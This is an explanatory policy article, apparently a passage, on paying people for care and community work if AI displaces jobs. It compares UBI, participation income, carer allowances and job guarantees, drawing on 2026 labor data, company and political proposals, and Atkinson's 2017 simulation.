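# Paying people for care and community work as a response to AI job loss

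## Job loss from AI and the ways to pay people outside ordinary jobs

Economists and politicians have proposed paying people for care and community work, among other measures, in case artificial intelligence (AI) removes a large share of paid jobs. For most adults below retirement age, a job is the main source of income. It also occupies their time, brings them into contact with other people and gives them a recognized place in society. But people do a lot of useful work outside jobs, such as raising children, looking after aging parents, and volunteering to run food banks and sports clubs. A government facing a shortage of jobs could send everyone money without conditions, pay people who take part in some useful activity, pay those who look after relatives, or hire people directly for care and community work.

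Governments have run or tested versions of these schemes for decades, but for other reasons, such as relieving poverty or getting through a recession. How far their experience applies here depends partly on the kind of job loss AI causes.

### The labor market in late 2026

AI has not produced mass unemployment in the United States. The unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, according to Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. The same month, Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, described a rate of 4.1% as very low while arguing that full employment should remain the goal of policy (Sperling (2026), in *On AI*).

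The unemployment rate fell, however, because the labor force shrank. The rate covers only people who have no job and are looking for one, so anyone who gives up looking drops out of the count. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected a gain of around 90,000, and the labor force shrank by about 178,000 that month and by 1 million over the year. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) gives a participation rate, the share of adults who work or seek work, of 61.8%. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics told clients that the economy was at or near full employment and had few idle people left to hire, while Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called the jobs report "shockingly weak". Dean Baker of the Center for Economic and Policy Research pointed out that with almost no net immigration, even 47,000 new jobs a month would probably keep unemployment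 from rising. Slow job growth therefore need not mean that AI is replacing workers.

White-collar employment looks weaker than employment overall. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an analysis by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, and RAISE US, which former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. They found about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than there would have been if growth had followed its 2005 to 2019 trend. The shortfall came mostly from employers hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs. The researchers name AI as one possible cause, alongside higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Their figure assumes that the earlier trend would have continued.

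Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records to follow millions of US workers through June 2026 and found no economy-wide displacement. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to replace human tasks, which is consistent with AI being a cause. However, the gap narrows when the researchers control for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI. They call their findings descriptive, not causal.

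Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, did not find the same trouble in a national household survey. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, or compared with older graduates and young people without degrees. Counting those who wanted a job but were not searching raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either. The two results can both be right, because a graduate who fails to find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop lowers employment in an exposed occupation without becoming unemployed.

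### Temporary and lasting job loss

A worker who loses a job to AI may need money for a few months or for the rest of her life. If other jobs are opening up, she needs an income, and perhaps training, until she finds one. If employers as a whole need less human labor, she may not find another job even after training.

In *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) forecast that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. They estimate that around 11 million workers (range 6 to 16 million) in declining occupations may have to switch to a different one, and that only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. Even under this fairly hopeful forecast, millions of people would have a long gap between jobs.

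Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, consider a more drastic change: AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people. Their model combines human cognitive work, H, with AI, and a parameter ω sets how easily one can replace the other. When ω is below zero, AI is a tool that still needs a person. When ω lies between zero and one, AI can do all the essential tasks alone. Dividing the model's expression for the share of income that goes to human work by its expression for the share that goes to AI gives

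human share ÷ AI share = β ÷ (1 − β) × (H ÷ AI)^ω

where β is the weight of human work in the mix. Suppose β is one half and the amount of AI grows to a hundred times the amount of human work. With ω at −0.5, workers receive ten dollars for every dollar that goes to the owners of AI. With ω at 0.5, they receive ten cents. The same growth in AI thus enriches workers relative to AI's owners in one case and nearly shuts them out in the other.

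Workers' share of income can fall without unemployment rising. Growiec and colleagues leave open how many people would lose their jobs, because that depends on the wages people will accept and how quickly robots take over physical work. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) instead emphasizes the balance between the tasks AI takes from people and the new tasks that appear for them. Nobody can yet judge that balance from employment figures, which lag behind the technology because firms take time to reorganize around it.

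The natural payments for a temporary shock go to people who lost work and stop when they find more. Payments of this type include severance pay, unemployment insurance, and wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a job at lower pay. Litan, in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, proposes similar insurance for workers displaced by AI. Because these payments go only to people who lost a job, they replace more of the lost income per dollar spent than a payment to everyone does. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), an unconditional payment gives employed and displaced workers the same sum, so the income gap between them does not change.

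Time-limited insurance fails if the jobs do not come back. Payments run out, retraining prepares people for vacancies that do not exist, and taxes on wages bring in less just as more people need support. If demand for labor falls permanently, governments need payments that do not end with a new job and revenue that does not come mainly from wages. But a government that treats a passing slump as permanent may support people outside the labor market for so long that they lose the skills and contacts they need to return.

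Sperling objects to unconditional payments because their supporters have presented them as a way to live with higher joblessness, not to prevent it. He would spend the money on creating jobs, many of them in care. His case rests partly on the harm unemployment does beyond the loss of pay, for which the evidence is strong. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Google DeepMind, reports that involuntary job loss damages life satisfaction and mental and physical health by more than the fall in income explains, and that the damage to wellbeing grows with time out of work. But retirees who left work by choice generally report high wellbeing, and volunteering or hobbies can provide some of what a job did. The review therefore supports giving people a choice and something to do, whether through a conventional job or in other ways.

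### The kinds of payment

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every adult, with no means test and no condition on what they do. No country has a permanent UBI. A participation income also has no means test, but it goes only to adults who work, study, care for someone, volunteer or are unable to do any of these. A paid-care scheme is any public payment to a person for looking after a relative, friend or child. Some schemes pay a carer allowance, usually far below a wage, to people who care for a set number of hours. Others employ the carer and pay a wage.

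In a public employment program, the state funds jobs directly, often in community services. A job guarantee is a public employment program that offers a job to every eligible person who wants one. It differs from workfare, in which people receive benefits only if they work, search for work or carry out assigned labor. Someone who turns down a guaranteed job forgoes its wage, but under workfare she can lose the benefit she lives on for refusing a placement.

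| Scheme | Recipient | What the payment is for | How officials check | Usual level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Every adult | Nothing in particular | Identity and residence | One flat sum; proposals run from a small dividend to enough to live on |
| Participation income | Every adult who takes part in a listed activity or is unable to | Work, study, care or volunteering | Proof of activity or of incapacity | One flat sum, usually below a full-time wage |
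| Carer allowance | People who care for a set number of hours | Care for a relative, friend or child | Need of the person receiving care, the carer's hours and often her earnings | Far below a wage |
| Carer's wage | Carers whom a public body or its contractor employs | Agreed hours of care | Assessment of need, a contract and visits | Around the minimum wage or above |
| Job guarantee | Everyone eligible who wants a job | Hours worked in a public or community job | Attendance and supervision | Often the minimum wage |

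More conditions mean a greater administrative burden, which includes the time, paperwork and stress of proving eligibility and what the state spends on checking it. An office that pays a UBI needs a register of residents, while one that pays a participation income also has to decide whether an activity such as coaching a children's football team for three hours a week counts, and then check that it took place. Care is especially hard to check because it happens in private homes and at all hours. Americans already spend about six working days a year on government bureaucracy, according to a book by Annie Lowrey that Coyle (2026) cites in *Unpaid Work in the AI Age*.

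Under an earnings cliff, a carer who earns slightly more than the limit loses the whole benefit, so an extra hour of paid work can leave the carer with less money overall. A taper instead withdraws the benefit gradually as earnings rise.

Economists use the word deadweight for spending on activity that people would have done without the payment. If a new allowance goes to 100 carers and 90 of them were already providing the same care, nine-tenths of the spending buys no additional care. That is a poor return if the aim is to increase care. But the 90 may have been living in poverty because they were doing this work unpaid, and a government may want to pay them for that reason alone.

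### What unpaid care is worth

National accounts leave out most unpaid care, so statisticians start by measuring the time people spend on it. In a time-use survey, a sample of people report what they did over a day, and statisticians scale the hours up to the population. The American Time Use Survey runs every year but is small, as Coyle notes, and most other rich countries collect such data less often. Care is hard to measure this way because people often do it alongside other tasks. If a diary records only one main activity at a time, an hour spent cooking while watching a confused parent is counted only as cooking.

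Analysts put a money value on hours of unpaid care in one of two ways. Replacement cost is what a paid worker would cost for the same hours. Opportunity cost is what the carer could have earned in that time. A woman who looks after her father for 20 hours a week provides 1,040 hours of care a year. At about $17 an hour, close to the 2024 US median for home care aides, the replacement cost is $17,680. If she could earn the average private-sector wage of $38.10 an hour, which Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) gives for November, the opportunity cost of the same care is $39,624.

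Job loss widens the gap between the two values. If AI eliminates the daughter's occupation and the best job she can find pays $12 an hour, the opportunity cost of her care drops to $12,480. If she can't find a job, it drops to zero. Replacement cost stays at $17,680 until care aides' pay changes, which might happen if many displaced workers apply for those jobs. A scheme that compensates carers for lost earnings would therefore pay least where jobs are scarcest. Replacement cost is a steadier basis for a wage, though it ties the value of family care to a low-paid occupation.

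National totals depend just as much on which wage is used. AARP, the US organization for older people, estimated in its 2023 report *Valuing the Invaluable* that about 38 million Americans gave 36 billion hours of unpaid care to adults in 2021. It valued those hours at $600 billion, using an average of $16.59 an hour, roughly what home care workers cost. At the average wage of November 2026, the same hours would be worth almost $1.4 trillion. Neither total estimates the budget for a public scheme, because a scheme would pay only some carers for some of their hours. The economy also would not gain the whole sum if the state began to pay. Coyle notes that official growth figures in Britain and the United States rose in the 1970s and 1980s partly because married women moved from unpaid work at home into paid jobs. Paying family carers could likewise raise measured output without increasing the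 amount of care.

### What a trial can isolate

People who sign up for a program differ from those who do not, so simply comparing the two groups can mislead. In a randomized trial, researchers avoid this problem by recruiting a group, paying a randomly chosen part of it and following everyone. The paid and unpaid groups should be alike on average in health, ambition and everything else, and a recession or a new technology will affect both, so the difference in their average outcomes estimates the payment's effect. The estimate is less certain when the groups are small, because small groups can differ by luck. If 70% of 1,000 unpaid participants have jobs and 67% of 1,000 paid ones do, the estimated effect is a fall of three percentage points, but the margin of error is about four points either way, so the true effect could be zero.

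Even a precise trial result covers only payments to a few people for a short time. Paying a thousand people in a large city does not change its wages or rents, but paying everyone in the country might, if employers had to offer more to attract cleaners and care aides, or if landlords raised rents because every tenant had more money. The country would also have to raise taxes to fund the payments, whereas trial participants receive the cash without paying higher taxes for it. Researchers can measure some effects on local prices by assigning whole villages or towns to receive money, but not the effects of a national tax.

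A trial's length can distort its results on labor supply, meaning how many people work or seek work and for how many hours. Few people will give up a career for a payment that ends in two years, so a short trial may understate how much a permanent income would reduce work. It could also overstate the effect on some decisions, if participants use the two years to study or stay at home with a baby because they know the chance will not return. Participants in past trials could usually find jobs if they wanted them, but where jobs are scarce, one person's decision to work less may open a job for someone else.

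Social norms are the hardest thing for a trial to reproduce, because its participants live among neighbors who still go to work. Chan and colleagues note that unemployed people can report higher wellbeing once they reach retirement age, even when their income and routine stay the same, because others no longer expect them to have a job. The review concludes that large shifts in working patterns can change such expectations, but that the old ones are likely to persist in the short term, especially if AI takes some people's jobs but not their neighbors'.

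## Proposals made in 2026 to fund care and community work

Most of the proposals Americans made in 2026 would keep paid work at the center of adult life and have the government provide more of it, often in care, teaching and community services. A few would also pay people who already look after relatives at home. Congress has enacted none of them, and most lack a cost estimate or a clear rule on who would qualify.

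### Plans from OpenAI and Anthropic

In April 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a twelve-page paper of policy ideas that it calls "intentionally early and exploratory" and invites others to challenge. One idea is to expand jobs in care, education and community services, which the company expects to last. OpenAI's summary, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, pairs this with "direct support recognizing caregiving as economically valuable work" but gives no amount for the support. The only sums in the summary are grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credit for using OpenAI's models, both for research on the ideas.

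The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, a news report on the full paper, describes the support as a "family benefit" that people could combine with part-time work, study or starting a business. It would therefore differ from carer allowances that stop once earnings pass a limit. But OpenAI's summary does not specify how much care someone would have to provide, or whether the benefit would shrink as earnings rose. The benefit could be anything from a small allowance for parents to something close to a participation income.

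Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, ties the proposals in its June *Economic Policy Framework* to the unemployment rate and describes three levels of disruption. At around 5% unemployment, it would set up investment accounts for all Americans, fund training and offer wage insurance, but it proposes no payment for care. At around 10%, it would give a monthly payment for basic needs to people who had used up their unemployment insurance and to new entrants to the labor market who had searched for some time without finding a job. The benefit would be higher for those who chose to work in fields with labor shortages, including child and elder care, education, health care, infrastructure and ecosystem restoration. Anthropic does not specify the amount of either payment.

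For example, one of two sisters whose father has dementia might lose her job as a bookkeeper, exhaust her unemployment insurance and take a job in a nursing home. She would get the higher benefit. Her sister, who left work years ago to look after their father and has not applied for a job since, would get nothing, although a nursing home would need paid staff to do what she does. If unemployment rose past its historical peaks, Anthropic would extend the payment to people who never qualified for unemployment insurance, which might include the second sister. OpenAI's family benefit would presumably cover her from the start.

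The unemployment rate is also an awkward trigger for a policy about care, because it doesn't count people who leave the labor force to look after a parent. In November 2026 the US rate was below the rate in even Anthropic's mildest scenario. Anthropic also recommends watching labor force participation, underemployment, wages and labor's share of national income, but sets no thresholds for them.

Anthropic proposes that the government spend much more on "human- and community-facing work" if unemployment exceeds its historical peaks. This would fill posts that employers have long struggled to fill and keep paid jobs available for people who want them. The company concedes that the second reason assumes work gives people something income alone does not, which is a value judgment, but says its case does not depend on it. It is less sure how to distribute money at that point, and considers UBI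 only one candidate, alongside public funds that invest in AI and part-ownership of AI companies for workers. Anthropic also warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could make a lasting one worse by entrenching the link between income and employment. That objection seems to apply to paying a higher benefit to people who take care jobs.

Both companies sell the systems that may displace workers, so they have a commercial interest in policies that make job loss more tolerable without restricting sales, especially if taxpayers pay most of the cost. However, both raise the possibility of new taxes on AI, and Anthropic says it would support rules to slow displacement if unemployment reached around 10% and the rules applied to every firm.

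### Sperling's case for new jobs

In his November essay, Sperling objects to any plan to share the gains from AI equally. His targets include UBI, "AI dividends" from a public fund that owns shares in AI companies, and universal basic capital, which would give people shares instead of cash.

Sperling thinks these plans underrate the purpose and social contact that people get from work. In 1933, when US unemployment stood at 24.9%, aides told President Franklin Roosevelt that sending checks could cost much less than work programs, which had to house, feed, transport and supervise people. Roosevelt chose the jobs anyway because he wanted to preserve people's self-respect as well as keep them from destitution. Sperling cites data showing that participants in one of these programs, the Civilian Conservation Corps, lived longer and earned 4.6% more over their lives. No comparable group received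 checks, so the data cannot show whether cash would have done as well.

Sperling also objects that a dividend would give people money without restoring their power to bargain over wages. When jobs are plentiful, he argues, employers have to compete for workers, who can then demand a share of what AI adds to productivity. He expects equal payments to use up the revenue available for creating jobs, and he says supporters of the payments overlook how much useful work lacks funding.

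Gene Sperling's essay *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* compares the cost of a universal basic income (UBI) with the cost of funding jobs. He published it in January to launch a policy lab at Georgetown University, according to Axios' *Gene Sperling unveils Economic Dignity Lab at Georgetown* (2026). Sperling puts the annual cost of the UBI that Andrew Yang proposed at over $3 trillion, and that of a plan by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at about $3.6 trillion. He calculates that for roughly $1 trillion less, the government could fund or subsidize 20 million jobs at $75,000 each and still afford child allowances, wage bonuses, and wage insurance or training. The jobs alone would cost $1.5 trillion. These are gross costs, and taxes would recover part of the money in either case. The comparison is also between paying everyone and funding jobs for 20 million people, so it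 supports jobs only if one thinks the other recipients need the money less.

Sperling calls the jobs he proposes "double dignity jobs" because they would give the worker decent pay and a career while helping someone else live with dignity. He counts 8 to 16 million Americans with disabilities such as autism, Down syndrome or cerebral palsy, but only about 1.5 million skilled workers who provide direct support. About 8 million students attend schools with no counselor. To guard against deadweight, he would require states to maintain their own spending rather than use federal money for jobs they already fund.

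Funding more care jobs may not be enough. About 40% of disability support workers leave within a year, many for routine jobs that pay better. Each replacement has to get to know the client, and meanwhile a parent or sibling may have to stop working to provide care. Sperling notes that Ai-jen Poo, a leading advocate for care and domestic workers, has long argued that better pay, training and career paths would make care workers more productive as well as recognize the moral worth of their work. If she is right, raising pay for existing jobs could improve care more than adding new jobs at the old wage. Higher pay would also mean that a fixed budget covers fewer jobs.

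Sperling is more cautious about unpaid care. He acknowledges that it is odd to treat looking after a neighbor's severely disabled child as a job but not looking after one's own. He would consider tax relief, or in some circumstances pay, if there were clear standards for work, safety and skills and strong protection against fraud.

### Guaranteed jobs

Sperling would fund millions of jobs but not guarantee one to everybody. In *With Unemployment Rising Under Trump, Pressley Renews Call for Federal Job Guarantee* (2026), Ayanna Pressley, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, calls for an enforceable legal right to a good job for every adult who seeks one. The federal government would fund the program and local bodies would run it. The work would include caring for children and older people, building transit systems and protecting the environment. Pressley bases her case mainly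 on racial discrimination, Black unemployment and protection against recessions. Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026) connects her resolution to AI and gives the minimum pay as $25 an hour.

A full-time job at $25 an hour pays $52,000 a year. At the 2024 median of about $17 an hour, a home care aide working the same hours earned about $35,000, so many aides would earn more by leaving for a guaranteed job. Pressley wants to put this pressure on low-wage employers. But a home care agency that depends on fixed public fees may be unable to match $25 unless the government raises those fees too. If it doesn't, some families could lose their aide while new public care jobs open elsewhere.

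The resolution would not itself create any jobs. The 2024 version, *Recognizing the duty of the Federal Government*, asked the House to recognize a federal duty to create a job guarantee, but Congress would have to pass a separate law to set one up. The *Federal Jobs Guarantee Development Act of 2026*, which Representative Bonnie Watson Coleman introduced in February, would start with a pilot. It would support family care, among other kinds of work, according to *Booker, Watson Coleman Reintroduce Legislation* by NJFAC, a group that campaigns for full employment.

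According to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a bill from Representative Greg Casar of Texas would tax large AI companies to fund new jobs, including some that improve access to child care and elder care. The tax rate would rise with unemployment. A new Work Protection Administration would distribute the money as grants to states, cities, nonprofits, unions and others. The bill does not offer a job to everyone who wants one, so the number of jobs would depend on how much the tax raised.

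### National service and the seven-to-one claim

National service programs pay young adults a modest living allowance to spend a fixed period, often a year, on work such as tutoring, disaster response or conservation. *Powering Workforce Resilience in the Age of AI* (Balfanz, Cochran and colleagues, 2026) proposes AmeriCorps, the main federal program, as an answer to the loss of entry-level jobs. *AI is eliminating the bottom rung. National service can replace it* (Jason Mangone and Vicky Hausman, 2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, calls for a larger program built around skilled trades and apprenticeships. That program would prepare people for careers in construction and energy as well as education and health care, so only part of the money would go to care.

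In *The case for universal basic service*, the investor Esther Dyson proposes two years of service for nearly all young adults. She assumes about 8 million participants at any time and $100,000 a year for each, or $800 billion a year. Her plan would involve more than 120 times as many people as serve now. The number of full-time service years has stayed at around 65,000 in recent years, according to an estimate reported by the Carnegie Corporation of New York.

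Mangone and Hausman claim that Americans prefer, by seven to one, earning support through national service to receiving direct financial support, and that only one in ten favors anything resembling a UBI. The figures come from a survey of over 3,000 people by the two organizations they lead, More in Common and the American Service Project. The American Service Project exists to promote national service.

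The survey's two options differed in job training as well as in whether people had to earn the money. More in Common's *An Unexpected Solution to AI Economic Uncertainty* describes one as earned financial support and job training through national service, and the other as direct financial support such as a UBI. A respondent who wanted young people to get training therefore had a reason to choose service even if she had nothing against unconditional cash. The researchers also defined national service as voluntary, mostly civilian work by young adults. More in Common does not print the exact question, but going by its description, the answers are weak evidence of whether the public would rather fund a UBI or pay a 55-year-old to look after her mother.

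Support for national service was weaker among Gen Z, the generation that would serve. About 65% of Gen Z respondents backed it, compared with 78% of all Americans in the American Service Project's figures. Respondents opposed mandatory service, but *Mandatory service can renew young people's faith* (Suozzi and Galloway, 2026) proposes a compulsory year.

Unconditional cash does better in other polls. The Western Journal, in an article critical of UBI, reports a survey by the Heartland Institute and Rasmussen in which 62% of voters, and 60% of self-identified conservatives, supported taxing technology companies to give every American a basic income. The pollsters asked about only one policy, and technology companies rather than respondents would pay for it. A person could easily support that policy and still choose national service if offered both.

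Blue Rose Research put a more relevant comparison to 12,000 Americans, asking what they would want if robots and AI did almost all paid work. In *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, Bharat Ramamurti, a former economic adviser to President Biden, reports that more people chose a job guarantee than a UBI, though middle-aged people split more evenly and consistent Democratic voters were more inclined toward a UBI. Asked whether aid should depend on some effort or contribution, respondents said yes by two to one, according to Sperling. That question is closer to the choice between a participation income and a UBI, and the majority is much smaller than seven to one. But it still concerns an imaginary economy and doesn't specify what would count as a contribution. CSAIP, a group that combines polling with policy design, includes arguments for and against in its surveys. Its *What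 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) cautions that the most popular policies may not be the best ones.

### The reply from supporters of unconditional cash

Supporters of a UBI answer that it already pays carers, because it pays everybody. A woman who looks after her father would receive it without proving that he is ill enough or that she spends enough hours with him. She would keep it if he went into the hospital for a month, if her brother took over on weekends, or if she picked up a few shifts at a shop. She would not lose that income the week her father died. She could also use the money to hire an aide and go back to work, which a payment for her own hours of care would discourage.

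Under a universal basic income (UBI), no official would have to enter a carer's home or decide whether sitting up at night with a frightened man counts as care. Sperling himself criticizes the work requirements in US welfare programs for their punitive paperwork and for ignoring unpaid care. He believes a better-designed "compact of contribution" can avoid these faults, but it would still need a list of what counts and someone to apply it. UBI supporters would rather let people decide for themselves what is worth doing. They also answer his point about wages by arguing that a worker with a guaranteed income can afford to turn down a bad job.

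Their reply is strongest for people whose care is irregular, hard to document or shared among relatives, and weaker for those who provide the most care. If a carer and her neighbor both receive $1,000 a month, she gets nothing extra for the 40 hours a week she spends caring for her father, and she may still be poor if those hours keep her out of paid work. An equal payment also does nothing directly for a disabled man who has no relatives and needs a service staffed by trained aides.

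Matt Bruenig, who writes on welfare policy, doubts that AI calls for a new scheme. Most Americans have no job at any given time, since the population includes children, retired people and full-time carers. Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, argues that welfare states already have ways to support people without earnings, and that more productive technology makes this easier to afford. In the United States, though, the programs he defends would have to grow substantially before most unpaid carers got an income from them.

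### Whether care work resists automation

The plans for new care jobs assume that machines will not soon do the work. Mangone and Hausman write that AI cannot substitute for human judgment and connection in the fields they favor. OpenAI calls care jobs durable, and Anthropic says more cautiously that some such roles "may prove more resistant". None of them offers much evidence. Anthropic cites official reports on shortages of teachers and health workers, but a shortage shows only that employers cannot find enough people at the wages they pay. A shortage may even speed up automation, because an agency that cannot hire has a strong reason to buy machines.

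Sperling relies on economists' projections and on what he thinks people want. He doubts that many would give up a dementia carer who hugs and sympathizes for a device that can make similar sounds. This is plausible for people who have the choice, but a woman who lives alone and has no visitors may have no company without an AI companion. A government short of money could offer her the companion instead of visits from an aide, whatever she would prefer.

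Care also consists of many different tasks, and an aide's paperwork and some of the company she provides are easier to automate today than her hands-on work. AI can already write visit notes, plan shifts, remind a client to take her pills and talk with her at night. A machine that lifts a frail man out of a bath needs strength, a safe grip and the ability to react if he panics. How fast robots will take over physical work is one of the questions that Growiec and colleagues leave open.

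Partial automation can still reduce the number of jobs. If software saves enough time for each aide to look after five clients instead of four, an agency with the same clients needs a fifth fewer aides. It could let them go, or keep them and take on more clients if someone will pay for the extra care. Sperling's figures for disability support suggest that the unmet need is large, so with enough public money AI could increase the amount of care without reducing the number of carers. With a fixed budget, it might reduce the number of carers without increasing the amount of care.

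The higher pay that Poo and Pressley call for would also make machines cheaper by comparison. Sperling accepts that minimum wages far above today's could eliminate some jobs this way, and he would offset the loss with publicly funded jobs. If machines became good at care, a government could still choose to pay people to provide it, but it would then be paying for human contact and for the jobs themselves, since machines could also provide the care.

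Even if care jobs last, they may not go to the people AI displaces. Sperling cites work by the economist David Autor and colleagues on US communities that lost factories to competition from China. Employment there recovered slowly through growth in health, education and other services, and the new jobs went more to people entering the labor market than to the former factory workers.

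## Atkinson's participation income

The British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a participation income as a compromise between a UBI and workfare. *The Case for a Participation Income* (Atkinson, 1996) argues for paying everyone who contributes to society, whether through a job or in some other way. *The Public Administration Case against Participation Income* (De Wispelaere and Stirton, 2007) quotes his list of people who would qualify. It includes employees, the self-employed, people off work through sickness or injury, people unable to work because of disability, and unemployed people who are available for a job. It also includes students and trainees on approved courses, people who look after young, elderly or disabled dependents, and people who do approved voluntary work.

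Most adults fit somewhere on this list, but a healthy man who lives off his savings and spends his days surfing does not. Atkinson recognized that a participation income would exclude some people who would have received a UBI.

### Why Atkinson wanted a condition but no means test

Atkinson's main aim was to make Britain less dependent on means-tested benefits. In the late 1970s these accounted for around a quarter of social security spending on people below pension age. By the 2010s the share was about four-fifths, according to *Reducing poverty and inequality through tax-benefit reform and the minimum wage* (Atkinson, Leventi and colleagues, 2017). A means-tested benefit shrinks as income rises, which works like a tax on earnings. If a woman loses 60 pence of benefit for every extra pound she earns, she has little reason to work longer hours. Some people entitled to the money also never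 claim it, because the rules are complicated or they are ashamed to.

According to McGann and Murphy in *Income Support in an Eco-Social State*, Atkinson's main objection to means testing was that it counts household income. If a man takes on extra shifts, his family's benefit falls, and his wife, who looks after his mother all day, may end up with no income of her own. A participation income would go to each adult regardless of what their partner earned.

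Atkinson wanted to improve social insurance (the pensions and unemployment benefits that workers earn through their contributions) and add the participation income to it, so that fewer people would need means-tested help. He thought it was a mistake to replace social insurance with a UBI, as many UBI supporters hoped to do.

Atkinson attached a condition because he did not believe an unconditional payment could win enough political support. Margaret Thatcher's governments had left a widespread worry about dependency on benefits, and several countries wanted benefits to support programs that moved people into jobs. De Wispelaere and Stirton place him among those who would prefer an unconditional payment if voters would accept one. He may still be right about the politics, at least in the United States, where most respondents to the poll Sperling reports wanted aid to depend on some contribution.

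### The 2017 simulation

Atkinson worked out the plan in more detail in his 2015 book *Inequality: What Can Be Done?* and then tested it with four colleagues. He died in January 2017 as they were finishing the paper. The team used EUROMOD, a computer model of European tax and benefit systems, to calculate the income each of 25,200 British households would have under the existing rules and under the proposed ones. The household data came from survey records updated to 2014.

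Every adult would get £75 a week, or £3,902 a year. Anyone receiving a state pension or another insurance benefit would get only enough to bring that benefit up to £75, so a pensioner on the full state pension would gain nothing. Child Benefit would rise roughly fourfold, from £20.50 to £89.15 a week for the first child and from £13.55 to £52.50 for each additional child.

Higher taxes would pay for all this. The researchers abolished the personal allowance, which had let people earn £10,000 a year before paying income tax. They replaced tax rates of 20% to 45% with rates of 30% to 65%, with a discount for low earners, and charged social insurance contributions from the first pound of earnings. They chose £75 because at that amount the extra revenue would just cover the extra spending.

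The paper works through the effects on a family with two children. In the table below, each parent with a job works 40 hours a week at the 2014 minimum wage. If only one parent has a job, the other receives unemployment insurance.

| Pounds a year | Two jobs, 2014 rules | Two jobs, participation income | One job, 2014 rules | One job, participation income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 26,250 | 26,250 | 13,125 | 13,125 |
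| Child Benefit | 1,773 | 7,377 | 1,773 | 7,377 |
| Unemployment insurance | 0 | 0 | 3,771 | 3,771 |
| Means-tested benefits | 3,215 | 0 | 6,765 | 516 |
| Participation income | 0 | 7,803 | 0 | 4,033 |
| Income tax | −972 | −5,966 | −486 | −2,983 |
| Social insurance contributions | −2,629 | −4,541 | −1,314 | −2,271 |
| Income after tax | 27,638 | 30,923 | 23,634 | 23,568 |

With two jobs, the family gains £3,285 a year, or about 12%. It pays nearly three times as much in tax and contributions and loses its means-tested benefits, but the two participation incomes and the higher Child Benefit more than make up for this. With one job, it is £66 worse off than under the 2014 rules. The unemployed parent already gets close to £75 a week in insurance benefit, so gains only £131 a year from the participation income, while the other parent pays tax from the first pound. Atkinson and colleagues note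 that the family would be much better off under the scheme if the unemployed parent had no right to insurance benefits. Many people who left work years ago to look after someone would be in this position.

The table also shows that the family's income falls by £7,355 when one parent loses a job under the participation income, compared with £4,004 under the 2014 rules. The fall is larger because the parent was already receiving the payment while working. Keeping the payment while working also gives people more reason to have a job. On average, a worker in the simulation would lose 45% of her earnings to the higher taxes and lower benefits that come with having a job, down from 51%. But she would lose 48 pence of each additional pound she earned, up from 36 pence, so she would have less reason to work longer hours.

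The package would considerably reduce inequality and poverty across the country. In the simulation, the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 100 (one person has all of it), falls from 31.9 to 26.2. This means the average gap between the incomes of two randomly chosen people shrinks from about 64% of the mean income to about 52%. The share of people in poverty, defined as having less than 60% of the 2014 median income, falls from 15.2% to 9.4%, and child poverty falls from 16.1% to 6.6%.

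About 43% of households would gain at least 5% of their income, and 21% would lose at least 5%. Nearly four-fifths of the poorest tenth would gain at least 5%, while over nine-tenths of the richest tenth would lose at least that much. Older households would do worse than households overall. Only 10% of those with someone aged 65 or over would gain at least 5%, and 39% would lose at least 5%, mainly because they would pay tax on all their income other than the basic pension. Atkinson and colleagues also tested a package that raised social insurance benefits instead. It would help far more older households but reduce poverty only to 12.2%, because many poor people receive no insurance benefits.

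The simulation did not test the participation condition. The survey data could not show who would meet it, so the simulation paid everyone, and its results describe a small UBI with a large increase in Child Benefit. Anyone with a job would meet the condition, so anyone it excluded would be out of work, and their households tend to have lower incomes. Poverty would therefore probably fall by less than the simulation suggests, unless the government used the money saved by excluding them to raise the payment. Some of that money would have to pay for checking claims.

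The researchers also assumed that everyone would keep the same job and hours. If higher taxes led people to work less, the revenue would no longer cover payments of £75 a week. Mass job loss would be a much larger shock to the budget. Each time a family like the one in the table lost one of its two jobs, the government would be £5,770 a year worse off, because it would collect less tax and pay more in unemployment benefits.

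Technequality, a European research project on technological change and inequality, also compared these payments in a model. It found that a conditional participation income and a negative income tax, which pays people less as their income rises, both balanced efficiency and fairness better than a UBI did. But a benefits office has to judge participation from forms and interviews, so it can't apply the condition perfectly, as a model can.

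### The trilemma

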